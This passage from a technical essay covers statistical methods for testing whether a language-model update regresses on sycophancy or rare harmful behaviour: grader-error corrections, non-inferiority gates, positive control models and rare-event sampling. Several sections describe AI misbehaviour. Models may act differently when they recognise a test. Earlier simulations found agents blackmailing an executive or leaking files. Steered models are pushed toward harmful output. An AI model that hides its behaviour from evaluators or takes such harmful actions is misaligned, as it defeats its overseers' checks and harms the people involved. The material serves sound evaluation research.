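Two families of methods estimate the true rate from flagged responses and a calibration set, which is a smaller sample with trusted human labels. The older one, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from disease screening and solves the first equation of this section for r:

r̂ = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / J

The calibration set supplies Se and Sp. For the old model, this gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 10 percent. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, pair this estimate with a confidence interval that covers both sampling error in the test and uncertainty about the grader. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance is

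Var(r̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

where p is the flagged rate, n the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of non-cases and cases in the calibration set. A cheap grader can make the first term negligible. The other two shrink only with more human labels, and dividing by J² inflates everything when the grader is poor.

The human labels may be more useful without the grader. If each model has its own calibration set of 1,000 randomly chosen responses, about 100 of which show the behavior, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 1.4 points even with unlimited automated grading. Counting the human labels directly gives 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human grading alone. At a behavior rate of 10 percent, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 93 percent.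 None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference, the second family, starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to reduce their sampling error. For a paired test, let d be each prompt's score of +1 (newly bad), −1 (newly good) or 0, as labeled by people, and d̂ the same score as labeled by the grader. Then

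δ̂ = (mean of d in the calibration set) + λ × (mean of d̂ in the grader-only set − mean of d̂ in the calibration set)

If the calibration prompts happen to produce unusually many newly bad responses, the grader will probably flag more responses there, and the second term adjusts for the difference. The original method sets λ to 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so it gives a poor grader little weight. With a fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased as long as the calibration prompts are a random sample of the test population, no matter how bad the grader is or whether it errs equally on the two models.

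Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for a single rate, prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen with any imperfect grader, and that PPI++ does at least as well as either. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90 percent intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. In three of the six combinations of grader and model pair, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate.

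Even 27 points is far too wide for a 2-point margin, because each calibration set held fewer than 50 labels. The next table shows how many prompts people would have to label in the praise example, grading both models' responses to each prompt. It assumes unlimited grader labels, a true discordant share of 6 percent, independent errors on the two responses, and 90 percent power when the models are equally good.

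| Grader | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| None, people label everything | 1,580 | 1,580 |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 3,190 | 1,220 |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 99% | 720 | 540 |

With the weaker grader, the original method needs twice as many hand-labeled prompts as using no grader, and even the best weighting saves less than a quarter of the labels. The stronger grader saves about two thirds. Improving the grader can therefore help more than running it on more responses.

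Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if the behavior rate differs between the calibration set and the test. Developers often enrich calibration sets with bad responses, because random samples contain few. If people label 50 percent of the calibration responses as cases and the praise grader flags 42.5 percent, plain prediction-powered inference adds the missing 7.5 points to the old model's flagged rate of 12.5 percent and reports 20 percent instead of the true 10. Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer here, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A developer who prefers PPI++ can sample at random, or oversample with known probabilities and weight the labels accordingly.

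### Allowing for calibration error in the threshold

An analyst can also leave the flagged rate as it is and move the threshold for passing. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a single model whose failure rate has to be below a fixed limit α. They first translate the limit into a flagged rate:

α′ = (1 − Sp) + J × α

The model passes if its flagged rate is below

α′ − z × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]

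where z is again 1.96. The first term under the root is ordinary sampling error. The other two widen the safety gap when the calibration set is small.

With the praise grader and a limit of 12 percent, α′ is 14 percent. If the grader labels 10,000 responses and the calibration set has 100 cases and 900 non-cases, the model passes only if fewer than 12.3 percent of its responses are flagged. Ignoring the calibration terms would put the threshold at 13.3 percent, which is too lenient. But with the 12.3 percent threshold, a model with a true rate of 10 percent, 2 points inside the limit, will fail more often than not, because its expected flagged rate is 12.5 percent.

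Feng and colleagues also derive when their test has more power than using only the human labels. For a true rate R, and with large samples, the condition is

J² > [α² × Se(1 − Se)/R + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

In this example, the left side is 0.56 and the right side is 0.71, so people should grade without the model's help. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, the false-pass rate stayed at its intended 5 percent, and the test beat human-only grading when the grader was good. Prediction-powered tests usually had even more power. An idealized version that knew the grader's exact error rates beat all of them, which suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from estimating those rates.

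Feng and colleagues describe their control of false passes as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows the false-pass rate to exceed its target by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for tiny calibration sets and rare failures.

The same idea extends to a comparison of two models if the grader errs equally on both. The new model passes if

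observed difference < J × Δ − 1.96 × √(SE² + Δ² × [Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀])

Because Δ is small, uncertainty about the grader hardly matters. With 7,060 shared prompts and the calibration set above, this uncertainty lowers the threshold from 0.59 to 0.58 points. A developer could apparently label 1,000 of the old model's responses once and reuse the labels for every update.

### One calibration set for two models

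Fiedler tested this shortcut in a situation much like an update. Qwen 2.5 7B served as the model in use and Gemma 3 12B as the challenger, with human-verified labels available only for Qwen. Both had answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key determined which answers were actually correct. A positive result here is a correct answer, so higher is better.

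In biology, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's responses and 0.09 on Gemma's. Most of this gap came from sensitivity, since the grader accepted 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
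| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration set for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, one set per model, same total number of labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the raw labels and the shared correction both made it look clearly worse, and the correction more than doubled the error. A gate based on either would have blocked an improvement. If the grader had been harsher on the old model instead, the gate could have passed a regression.

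The correction made the estimate worse because dividing by J, which is meant to undo the shrinkage of the true difference, also magnifies the extra terms that come from unequal errors. In the earlier example of subtler sycophancy, the raw difference was −0.9 points. Correcting it with the old model's J of 0.75 gives −1.2 points, even further from the true difference of +2.

PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval excludes the true value. Fiedler regards this as a failure of the method under a very poor grader. Chance may also have contributed, because the study used a single random split into calibration and test questions, and the method is unbiased only on average over such splits.

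The mathematics questions show that checking the assumption can miss a problem. Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on Gemma and 0.52 on Qwen, and the 95 percent interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma was truly 0.3 points better, yet the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9. Fiedler therefore treats J and the gap in J as warning signs and does not propose values at which a comparison is safe.

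### Calibration data for each model

A release test needs human labels for both models. Fiedler suggests that once developers find that a grader is stable across a set of models, they can share calibration data in later evaluations. This is risky for updates because the new model was not in that set, and its style may be what changed.

Verifying equal errors for each new model would also take more labeling than it saves. To show that specificity differs by less than about half a percentage point between two models, the developer would need roughly 14,600 labeled non-cases from each, while grading the whole praise test by hand would take only 3,152 labels. Smaller samples can detect only large differences. For example, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 60 percent with 90 percent power takes about 105 true cases per model, or around 1,000 random responses if 10 percent of them are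 true cases.

The safer design is to draw a random sample of the test prompts, have people label both models' responses to them, and combine these labels with the grader's through PPI++. The praise example would need about 1,220 prompts with the weaker grader and 540 with the stronger one. The sample has to include responses that the grader did not flag, because reviewing only flagged responses would reveal its false alarms but none of the cases it missed. The labelers should not know which model wrote a response, since their expectations could introduce the unequal errors that the labels are supposed to remove.

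If the prompts stay the same, the developer can reuse the old model's human labels in the next test and label only the new model's responses. If the grader changes, the developer only needs to run the new grader on the responses that are already labeled. A developer that tries several graders or grading prompts and keeps the best should choose among them on data separate from the calibration set. Feng and colleagues warn that selecting a grader on the calibration set raises the false-pass rate.

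All of these corrections rely on the human labels being correct, which is doubtful for sycophancy because individual experts agree poorly about it. If the labelers have a J of 0.9 against the developer's definition of overpraise, and their error rates are the same for both models, a true regression of 2 points will appear as 1.8 points even after a perfect correction. Having several people label each response and settle their disagreements reduces this error but raises the cost per label.

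## Could the test have detected a regression at all?

Even if every label is correct, a new model that has regressed can pass a non-inferiority test, because the test may be unable to detect the regression. Assay sensitivity is a test's ability to detect a real difference of the size that matters. When a superiority test finds a difference, the result itself is evidence of assay sensitivity. Schumi and Wittes point out that a non-inferiority test has no such internal check.

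Suppose 85 percent of patients recover on a new antibiotic and 85 percent on the established one. Both drugs may work. Neither may work, if 85 percent of patients would recover without treatment. Or one drug may be better, but the trial was too poor to show it, perhaps because many patients in both groups stopped taking their tablets. The recovery rates fit all three explanations. According to the FDA, American regulations have said since 1985 that the report of such a trial should assess whether the trial could have detected a difference.

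Even a well-run trial can lack assay sensitivity. The FDA notes that good trials of treatments for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo. The largest placebo-controlled trial of aspirin after a heart attack found no effect, although the other trials all favored aspirin. A non-inferiority trial run under the same conditions could have found a placebo non-inferior to aspirin.

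### How carelessness helps a new treatment pass

Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme case in which a trial's randomization is so flawed that half the patients in each group receive the new treatment and half the old one. The two groups will have similar results however different the treatments are. A superiority trial with this flaw would probably find no difference, but a non-inferiority trial would very likely find the new treatment non-inferior.

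Milder faults also make it harder to detect a difference between treatments. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, is especially concerned about patients who switch to the other group's treatment soon after the trial begins. The FDA also lists loose entry criteria, poor measurement and patients who drop out, and warns that analysts usually cannot adjust for poor quality afterwards.

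Tests of language models can have similar faults. If a configuration error sends a quarter of the new model's prompts to the old model, a true regression of 2 points will appear as 1.5 points. In the praise example, with 1,576 shared prompts and a 2-point margin, this raises the false-pass rate from 2.5 to about 13 percent. A script that records every timeout or unreadable grade as "no overpraise" can also shrink the measured difference. Errors that only add random noise are less dangerous, because they widen the confidence interval and make the test harder to pass.

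### Constancy and the three-arm trial

Without a placebo group, researchers have to assume that the established drug still has the effect it had in earlier trials. This is the constancy assumption, and M1, the drug's presumed effect over placebo, depends on it. Fleming's example is vancomycin, an antibiotic to which some bacteria have become resistant. If a trial compares a new antibiotic with vancomycin in patients with resistant infections, the new drug may appear as effective as vancomycin even though neither works.

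A three-arm trial tests the assumption directly by assigning patients at random to the new drug, the established drug or placebo. If the established drug beats placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial could evidently detect an effect of that size. EMA considers this the best design scientifically but often hard to justify ethically. A placebo arm may be acceptable if the disease is brief or progresses slowly, and if a limited period on placebo does no lasting harm. In a two-arm trial, EMA expects researchers to compare the established drug's results, the patients, the missing data and the departures from protocol with those in earlier trials.

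A developer that runs the old and new models side by side can estimate δ without old results, but it needs constancy if it reuses stored responses or relies on past evidence that the prompts provoke the behavior. A stored baseline can become outdated within a day. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nano moral dilemmas with an ordinary instruction to think step by step, and at least half of its answers expressed no uncertainty. One day later, with the same prompt and the same hosted deployment, every answer on a subset of 30 dilemmas expressed some uncertainty. They attribute the change to drift in the deployment.

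A simple check is to compare how often the grader flags the old model's responses now with how often it flagged them in the last test. If it flagged 158 of 1,576 responses last time and flags 12 now, the developer should find out why before looking at the new model's result.

### When every score is zero

Cooper and Velásquez also encountered a floor effect, in which scores are so close to the minimum that differences can hardly show. They tested whether a prompt that makes a model reason through a dilemma as a story would reduce sycophancy. They ran four models with the story prompt and with the ordinary one, and measured how often each model echoed the user's opinion, retracted an answer under pushback or accepted a false premise. The sycophancy rate was 0 percent in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt and test, and 3.3 and 6.7 percent in the other two. They concluded that the instrument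 was saturated, not that the story prompt had no effect.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the zeros have other possible explanations. The 720 responses give only 30 per cell, and even if those 30 are independent, finding zero cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may also have missed cases, or the models may have stopped doing these things.

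Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0, 3.3 and 0 percent on the three earlier tests under the ordinary prompt, but it can still be sycophantic in other ways. Under the same prompt, it validated the user's feelings 80 percent of the time on ten open-ended requests for advice from the ELEPHANT benchmark. Validating feelings is a different behavior from retracting a correct answer, so this result does not prove that the earlier tests missed anything.

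For a non-inferiority gate, a floor makes passing both easy and cheap. If the grader flags no response from either model on n shared prompts, the upper limit of the score interval for δ is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

This falls below 2 points with only 189 prompts, compared with about 1,580 in the praise example. A developer could therefore pass more models with fewer prompts by choosing ones that don't provoke the behavior being tested.

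Scores near the maximum cause a similar problem. Cooper and Velásquez ran models on ELEPHANT's two-sided quarrels, and under the ordinary prompt the models told both parties that they were not at fault in 90 to 100 percent of cases. If the old model's rate is 99 percent, a new model cannot be more than 1 point worse, so it can never exceed a 2-point margin.

### A gate that ignored its own grader

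A test can also fail after the grading step. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The study used generated test conversations, each with five to nine user turns. A language model graded every conversation, and an automated gate decided whether it passed. People then read the transcripts.

In one batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring faults that people found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The pooled figure is about 18 percent, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate because what was counted differed between batches.

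The gate passed all 220 conversations, although the grader had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 concerned the confirmation of an order or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had no category for such faults, and the grader put 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

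The 18 percent should not be applied to other systems, because the evidence comes from one agent, the test conversations contained an unusually large share of the faults that the gate handled worst, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. The notes may also include false alarms, since nobody checked them individually. But these limitations do not affect the finding that the gate was disconnected in the software. If a developer had run an old and a new model through this gate on 220 shared conversations and neither had crashed, both would have had a failure rate of zero. The upper limit for δ would have been 1.7 points, so the new model would have passed at a margin of 2 points, however badly it handled people's orders. Correcting for known grader error could not have helped, because the gate would have raised no flags to correct.

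### Running a positive control model

Language model developers can add a third arm without the ethical problem, because no user has to talk to the worse model. A positive control model is a model known to show more of the behavior. It might be the old model with a system prompt that tells it to praise generously, a copy fine-tuned on flattering responses, or a version that the developer once withdrew. The procedure has four steps:

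1. Have people label a sample of the control's responses and the old model's, to establish how much more often the control overpraises.
2. Run the old model, the new model and the control on the same prompts, with the same software, grader, analysis and release rule.
3. Accept a pass by the new model only if the control fails.
4. If the control passes too, report that the test was uninformative, and repair it before testing again.

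The second step has to include the release rule. If the coffee agent's developers had checked only whether the grader noticed planted faults, they could have wrongly concluded that their gate worked. Running a deliberately faulty agent through the gate would have revealed the broken connection, because the agent would have passed.

The control's failure is informative only if the new model passes on the same prompts. A non-inferiority test fails every model if the sample is small enough. With 100 prompts, even a second run of the old model would usually fail. If the new model passes, too few prompts cannot be the reason the control failed.

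EMA wants the protocol of a drug trial to specify in advance how researchers will assess assay sensitivity. Language model tests need the same rule, because a developer that sees both the new model and the control pass will be tempted to decide that the control was badly made.

### How strong should the control be?

A grossly flattering model is easy to build as a control, but catching it tells the developer little about whether the test can detect a small regression. Suppose the control overpraises in 90 percent of its responses, 80 points more than the old model. A test that registers only a tenth of any true difference would still measure an 8-point rise and reject the control, but it would measure a 2-point regression as 0.2 points.

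The table below gives the probability that controls of different strengths fail the gate in the praise example. For the two milder controls, it assumes that 6 percent of the prompts appear discordant.

| True rise in overpraise | Test shows the full rise | Test shows half of it | Test shows a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 97.5% | 63% | 17% |
| 4 points | over 99% | 97.5% | 26% |
| 80 points | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

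The first row also applies to a new model whose true regression equals the margin. Such a model would pass the worst of these tests 83 percent of the time, and the gross flatterer would not reveal the problem. A control near Δ would usually reveal it, but would often miss the flaw in the test that shows half of every difference, because the control fails that test 63 percent of the time.

The pass-or-fail verdict on the control is therefore too coarse to detect a partial loss of sensitivity. The share of the control's known rise that the test recovers is a better measure. If the control is known to be 4 points worse and the test measures a 2-point rise, the test recovers half. With 1,576 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the measured rise extends about 1.2 points either way, so the recovered share is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way for a 4-point control and 60 for a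 2-point control. Reducing the uncertainty for the 2-point control from 60 to 20 percentage points would take nine times as many prompts. A stronger control gives a more precise estimate of the recovered share, but the estimate is less relevant to regressions near Δ. It therefore makes sense to run at least two controls, one near Δ and one several times larger.

A regression's strength depends on both how blatant the behavior is and how often it occurs. A developer could create a 2-point rise by using the gross flatterer's responses for one prompt in 40 and fresh responses from the old model for the rest, but every added case would be easy to recognize. If the new model's flattery is subtler, the grader may miss it even if it caught every planted case.

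For a harder check, the developer could collect responses that people have labeled as just past the threshold for overpraise, and swap them for the old model's acceptable responses on 32 of the 1,576 prompts. This raises the rate of overpraise by 2.0 points, and people need to label only the responses swapped in and out. The method checks the grader, the analysis and the gate, but not whether the prompts provoke overpraise, because the developer inserted it. Checking that requires a model to answer the prompts itself. The developer can fine-tune several versions for different lengths of time and keep those whose labeled rates lie just below and just above the margin.

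### Does an induced behavior resemble an accidental one?

A model told to flatter is likely to do so everywhere, often in stock phrases, and may praise a user for asking about a train timetable. A regression that training produces by accident can be more selective, appearing only when users share their own writing, for example, or object to criticism. The model told to flatter can then fail the test on bland prompts that would never trigger the accidental regression, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the prompts are adequate.

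The control may also show a different form of the behavior than the regression does. Detecting a control trained to give excessive compliments would not show whether the test could detect a model that validates users' doubts and fuels their anger, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did.

A version withdrawn after release avoids part of this problem, because ordinary training produced its faults. It is probably the most realistic control a developer can have. But it represents only one past failure, and the developer may since have written prompts and grading instructions to catch it. The test could therefore be very good at detecting a repeat of that failure but still miss most other regressions.

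Developers can reduce the gap between induced and accidental behavior, but not close it. They can fine-tune the control on real unwanted responses from earlier models instead of invented ones. They can also show people a mixture of induced and accidental cases and ask which is which. If people can easily tell them apart, the induced cases may also be easier for the grader to detect.

Medicine has a firmer comparison because a placebo lacks the drug's active ingredient in every trial, but no single control model represents all the ways a new model could become sycophantic. A control model that passes is strong evidence against the test, while one that fails shows only that the test can detect sycophancy of that kind and strength.

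### Stale prompts, late failures and recognized tests

Prompts become less likely to provoke a behavior once models have been trained on them or on similar examples. Cooper and Velásquez suspect this happened with two published scenarios that let an AI agent blackmail an executive or leak company files. Earlier work had reported blackmail rates of up to 96 percent in such simulations, but in their 48 runs with four newer models, no model took the harmful action. They had preregistered that if there were no harmful actions under the ordinary prompt, they would report that the story prompt's effect could not be measured.

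Cooper and Velásquez think the most likely explanation for the zeros is that the scenarios have been public long enough for developers to train against them. The models could also have become safer in general, and the zeros don't distinguish between these explanations. Part of the test was also insensitive because the responses in all 12 blackmail runs with the story prompt ended before the model stated its action, so none could count as harmful. Cooper and Velásquez report that the reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail.

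Stale prompts are most misleading when only the new model has been trained on them, because it will then look better than the old model on the test even if it is no better in use. A control built from the old model would not reveal this, because the old model was not trained on those prompts. The developer can also build a control from the new model and write fresh prompts of the same kind for each release. If the new model's advantage disappears on the fresh prompts, the old set is no longer a fair comparison.

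Tests with short conversations miss behavior that appears later. Suppose both models give in to the user in 5 percent of first responses, but by the tenth turn the old model has given in at least once in 20 percent of conversations and the new one in 30 percent. A single-turn test would show no difference. Five turns may also be too few. In SYCON Bench's five-turn debates, GPT-4o on average kept its position almost to the last turn, so the benchmark could reveal little about a model that first gives in at the eighth.

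Longer test conversations help only if the grader considers the earlier turns. Zhang and colleagues found that the coffee agent's automated checks did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on faults that depended on the whole conversation. In one case, the user asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine, and then told the agent to confirm the order. The grader could judge the agent's response only by checking what the agent had proposed three turns earlier. A control for late behavior should therefore act normally at first and begin to flatter only after several turns.

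A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose the old model overpraises in 10 percent of responses in both testing and real use, while the new model overpraises in 10 percent of test responses and 14 percent of real ones. The test will show no regression, but users will experience a regression of 4 percentage points. An ordinary positive control, such as a model told to flatter, won't reveal this problem because it will flatter whether or not it recognizes the test.

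The developer can compare each model's rate of flattery on the test prompts with its rate on a random sample of real opening messages, presented as they would be in normal use. If the gap is larger for the new model than for the old one, the new model may be telling the test apart from real use, although it may also handle some subjects worse. The developer can also test a control model fine-tuned to flatter only when a conversation looks real. If the control never flatters during the test, something in the prompts distinguishes them from real use. If it does flatter, the prompts are realistic enough that the control can't tell them apart from real use, but a more capable new model still might.

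## How can rare behaviors be tested?

If a behavior occurs only once in thousands of conversations, a developer may find no bad responses even with realistic prompts and a sensitive grader. The old and new models then both have an observed rate of zero, and the developer has to work out how high the true rates could still be.

### What zero events can rule out

Suppose the new model answers 3,000 randomly drawn prompts and never endorses stopping prescribed medicine. If its true rate is p and the responses are independent, the probability of no events in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

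(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This result is called the rule of three. For 3,000 responses the limit is 0.1 percent, which would still allow 1,000 events in a million eligible conversations a day. A gate with a false-pass rate of 2.5 percent uses ln 0.025 instead, which gives a limit of 3.7 / n, or 0.12 percent for 3,000 responses.

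A new model can pass without any data on the old one if it produces no events in enough responses. The old model's rate can't be below zero, so δ can't exceed the new model's rate. If Δ is 1 in 10,000, about 37,000 responses without an event are enough. A model with a true rate of 1 in a million would pass about 96 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would almost always fail, even if the old model were no better. For a behavior that common, the developer has to compare the two models.

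### The cost of ruling out a doubling

Suppose the old model fails in 1 of every 10,000 responses and the margin Δ is also 1 in 10,000, so that a doubling of the failure rate is unacceptable. If the two models have the same true failure rate, the sample-size formula for independent samples gives about 157,000 responses per model for 80 percent power and 210,000 for 90 percent. With 157,000 responses, the developer can expect only about 16 failures from each model. Giving both models the same prompts halves the required number of responses if half of each model's failures occur on prompts where the other also fails.

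With so few events, the normal approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose the developer collects only 10,000 responses per model and uses the simple interval. If the new model produces no events, the interval's upper limit is below 1 in 10,000 however many events the old model produces, so the new model passes. A new model with a true rate of 2 in 10,000 produces no events 13.5 percent of the time, so the false-pass rate is more than five times the intended 2.5 percent.

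Exact methods avoid this problem. The number of rare events in a large sample closely follows a Poisson distribution, which is lopsided when the expected count is small. If the margin is a ratio of 2 and both models gave the same number of responses, the exact test assumes that the new model's rate is exactly twice the old model's. Each observed event then has a two-in-three chance of having come from the new model. The P value is the probability, under that assumption, that the new model would produce as few of the events as it did, or fewer.

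If each model shows 16 events in 157,000 responses, this P value is 0.038, and the new model fails. The same counts still rule out an absolute increase of 1 in 10,000, since the upper limit for δ is about 0.7 in 10,000. The ratio test is harder to pass because it doubles the old model's count, along with the sampling error in that count. It needs about 330,000 responses per model for 80 percent power. The new model also can't pass the ratio test unless the old model shows at least four events, because three events from the old model and none from the new one give a P value of 0.037.

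### A hundred false alarms for each true event

A grader with 99 percent specificity wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless responses. At a behavior rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 100 false alarms for each true event. In the test with 157,000 responses per model, the grader would flag about 16 true events and 1,570 harmless responses from the old model. If the new model's rate were twice as high, it would have about 16 more flags, but the difference between the two totals would vary by about 56 by chance alone. Unless the flagged responses were reviewed further, the comparison would need about 16 million responses per model.

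The grader would also have to flag harmless responses from both models at almost the same rate. If its specificity were 99.00 percent on one model and 98.99 percent on the other, the flag rates would differ by as much as if the behavior had regressed by the full margin.

The remedy is to have people or a much more reliable grader review every flagged response again, without knowing which model wrote it. This takes about 3,200 reviews for the two models instead of 314,000. This second review must confirm very few false alarms. If reviewers confirm 1 percent of them, they add about 16 false events to each model's count. The new model's true rate could then double while its measured rate rose by only half. A third review of the confirmed cases takes little work because there are few of them, although a response that misled the grader and one reviewer may well mislead another.

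Randomly checking unflagged responses gives only a loose limit on how many events the grader missed. If people read 3,000 of them and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent, or about 155 missed events per model, which is ten times the expected number of true events. Lowering this limit to 0.01 percent would take 30,000 readings. The developer can use reviewers' time better by setting the first grader's threshold low, so that it misses little, and by sampling more heavily from the responses it almost flagged. Each reviewed response then needs a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A positive control model can supply known cases for checking the grader's sensitivity.

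### Enriching the test with risky prompts

If a rare behavior occurs mainly in certain conversations, the developer can test more of those and then reweight the results to match real traffic. For each kind of prompt s, let W be its share of traffic, n the number of test prompts and x the number of events. The estimated behavior rate is

rate = Σₛ Wₛ × xₛ / nₛ

In the following invented example, 1 percent of eligible conversations mention doubts about a medicine, and each model answers 10,000 prompts of each kind.

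| | Doubts about medicine | Other prompts | Rate in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% | |
| Old model's events | 80 | 0 | 0.8 in 10,000 |
| New model's events | 100 | 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 |

Without reweighting, the rates would be 40 and 50 in 10,000, which would greatly exaggerate both the problem and the difference between the models. After reweighting, the difference, δ, is 0.2 in 10,000. Counting only the risky prompts, its upper limit is about 0.46 in 10,000, well below a margin of 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would need a million responses per model for the same precision, because only 1 percent of them would concern medicine.

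The test is weakest on ordinary prompts, which make up almost all of the traffic. Zero events in 10,000 of them is still consistent with a rate of up to 3.7 in 10,000. To pass with the 2.5 percent error rate split between the two groups, the new model would have to show no events on about 87,000 ordinary prompts. The developer can skip this only by assuming that the behavior never occurs outside the risky group. That assumption is least safe after an update, which may have introduced the behavior in new subjects.

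The weights can also be wrong. If the risky group is 2 percent of traffic instead of the assumed 1 percent, its contribution to δ doubles. A sample of 10,000 conversations estimates a 1 percent share only to within about a fifth of its value. Outside evaluators may have no such sample because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

### Asking the same question again

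A developer can also sample many responses to each risky prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When the models gave one response per request, choosing the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the models gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama responded harmfully at least once to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. The models' safety ranking changed with the number of responses sampled.

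This measure rises as more samples are drawn, so it is not a behavior rate. It is also sensitive to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag 63 percent of requests at least once in 10,000 tries, even if every response were harmless. The automated grader probably had a lower false-alarm rate than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B, where only 17.9 percent of requests ever produced a flag. For a non-inferiority test, the developer should average the estimated probabilities across prompts and compare those averages.

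Repeated sampling shows how a model handles the prompts in the set, but the results can be misleading about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each without adversarial tricks. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful response was 19 percent with the worst rewording but about 1 in a million with the original wording, so a million responses to the original would have revealed almost nothing about this risk.

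### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling saves responses by drawing them from a model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues built such a model by adding a fixed vector to the target model's internal activations, which pushed its responses toward the unwanted behavior. They then corrected for the push:

rate = average of [P_target(response) / P_steered(response)] × (1 if bad, 0 if not)

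If the target would give a particular bad response once in a million tries and the steered model gives it once in 100, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an event. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but only if the steered model can produce every bad response that the target can. In practice, if it produces one kind of failure too rarely, that failure will usually be missing from the sample, so most estimates will be too low and the error won't be visible in the sample.

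On harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered responses per prompt generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues excluded prompts for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful response, so the agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy in the rarest cases. They also tested two models for sycophancy and hallucination, using 20 leading prompts for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has. It doesn't reduce grading errors, because it estimates how often the grader would flag the target model's responses.

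Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw all text from the target model rather than a steered one. They pause generation at intervals and group the unfinished responses. Groups that look likely to end in the rare behavior get more continuations, each with a smaller weight, so the group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, though poor grouping makes it noisy.

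For one story prompt, a very small model produced toxic text with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. One version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. This version was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as many samples. A version that grouped the responses by toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling.

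Liu and colleagues also lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which changed the definition of the event. Reusing their method's samples gave estimates within 15 percent of the reference. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58 percent too low, because the sampling had concentrated on the original event. An update could lead to a similar underestimate if the developer tunes a steered model to the old model's failures and the new model fails differently.

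### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

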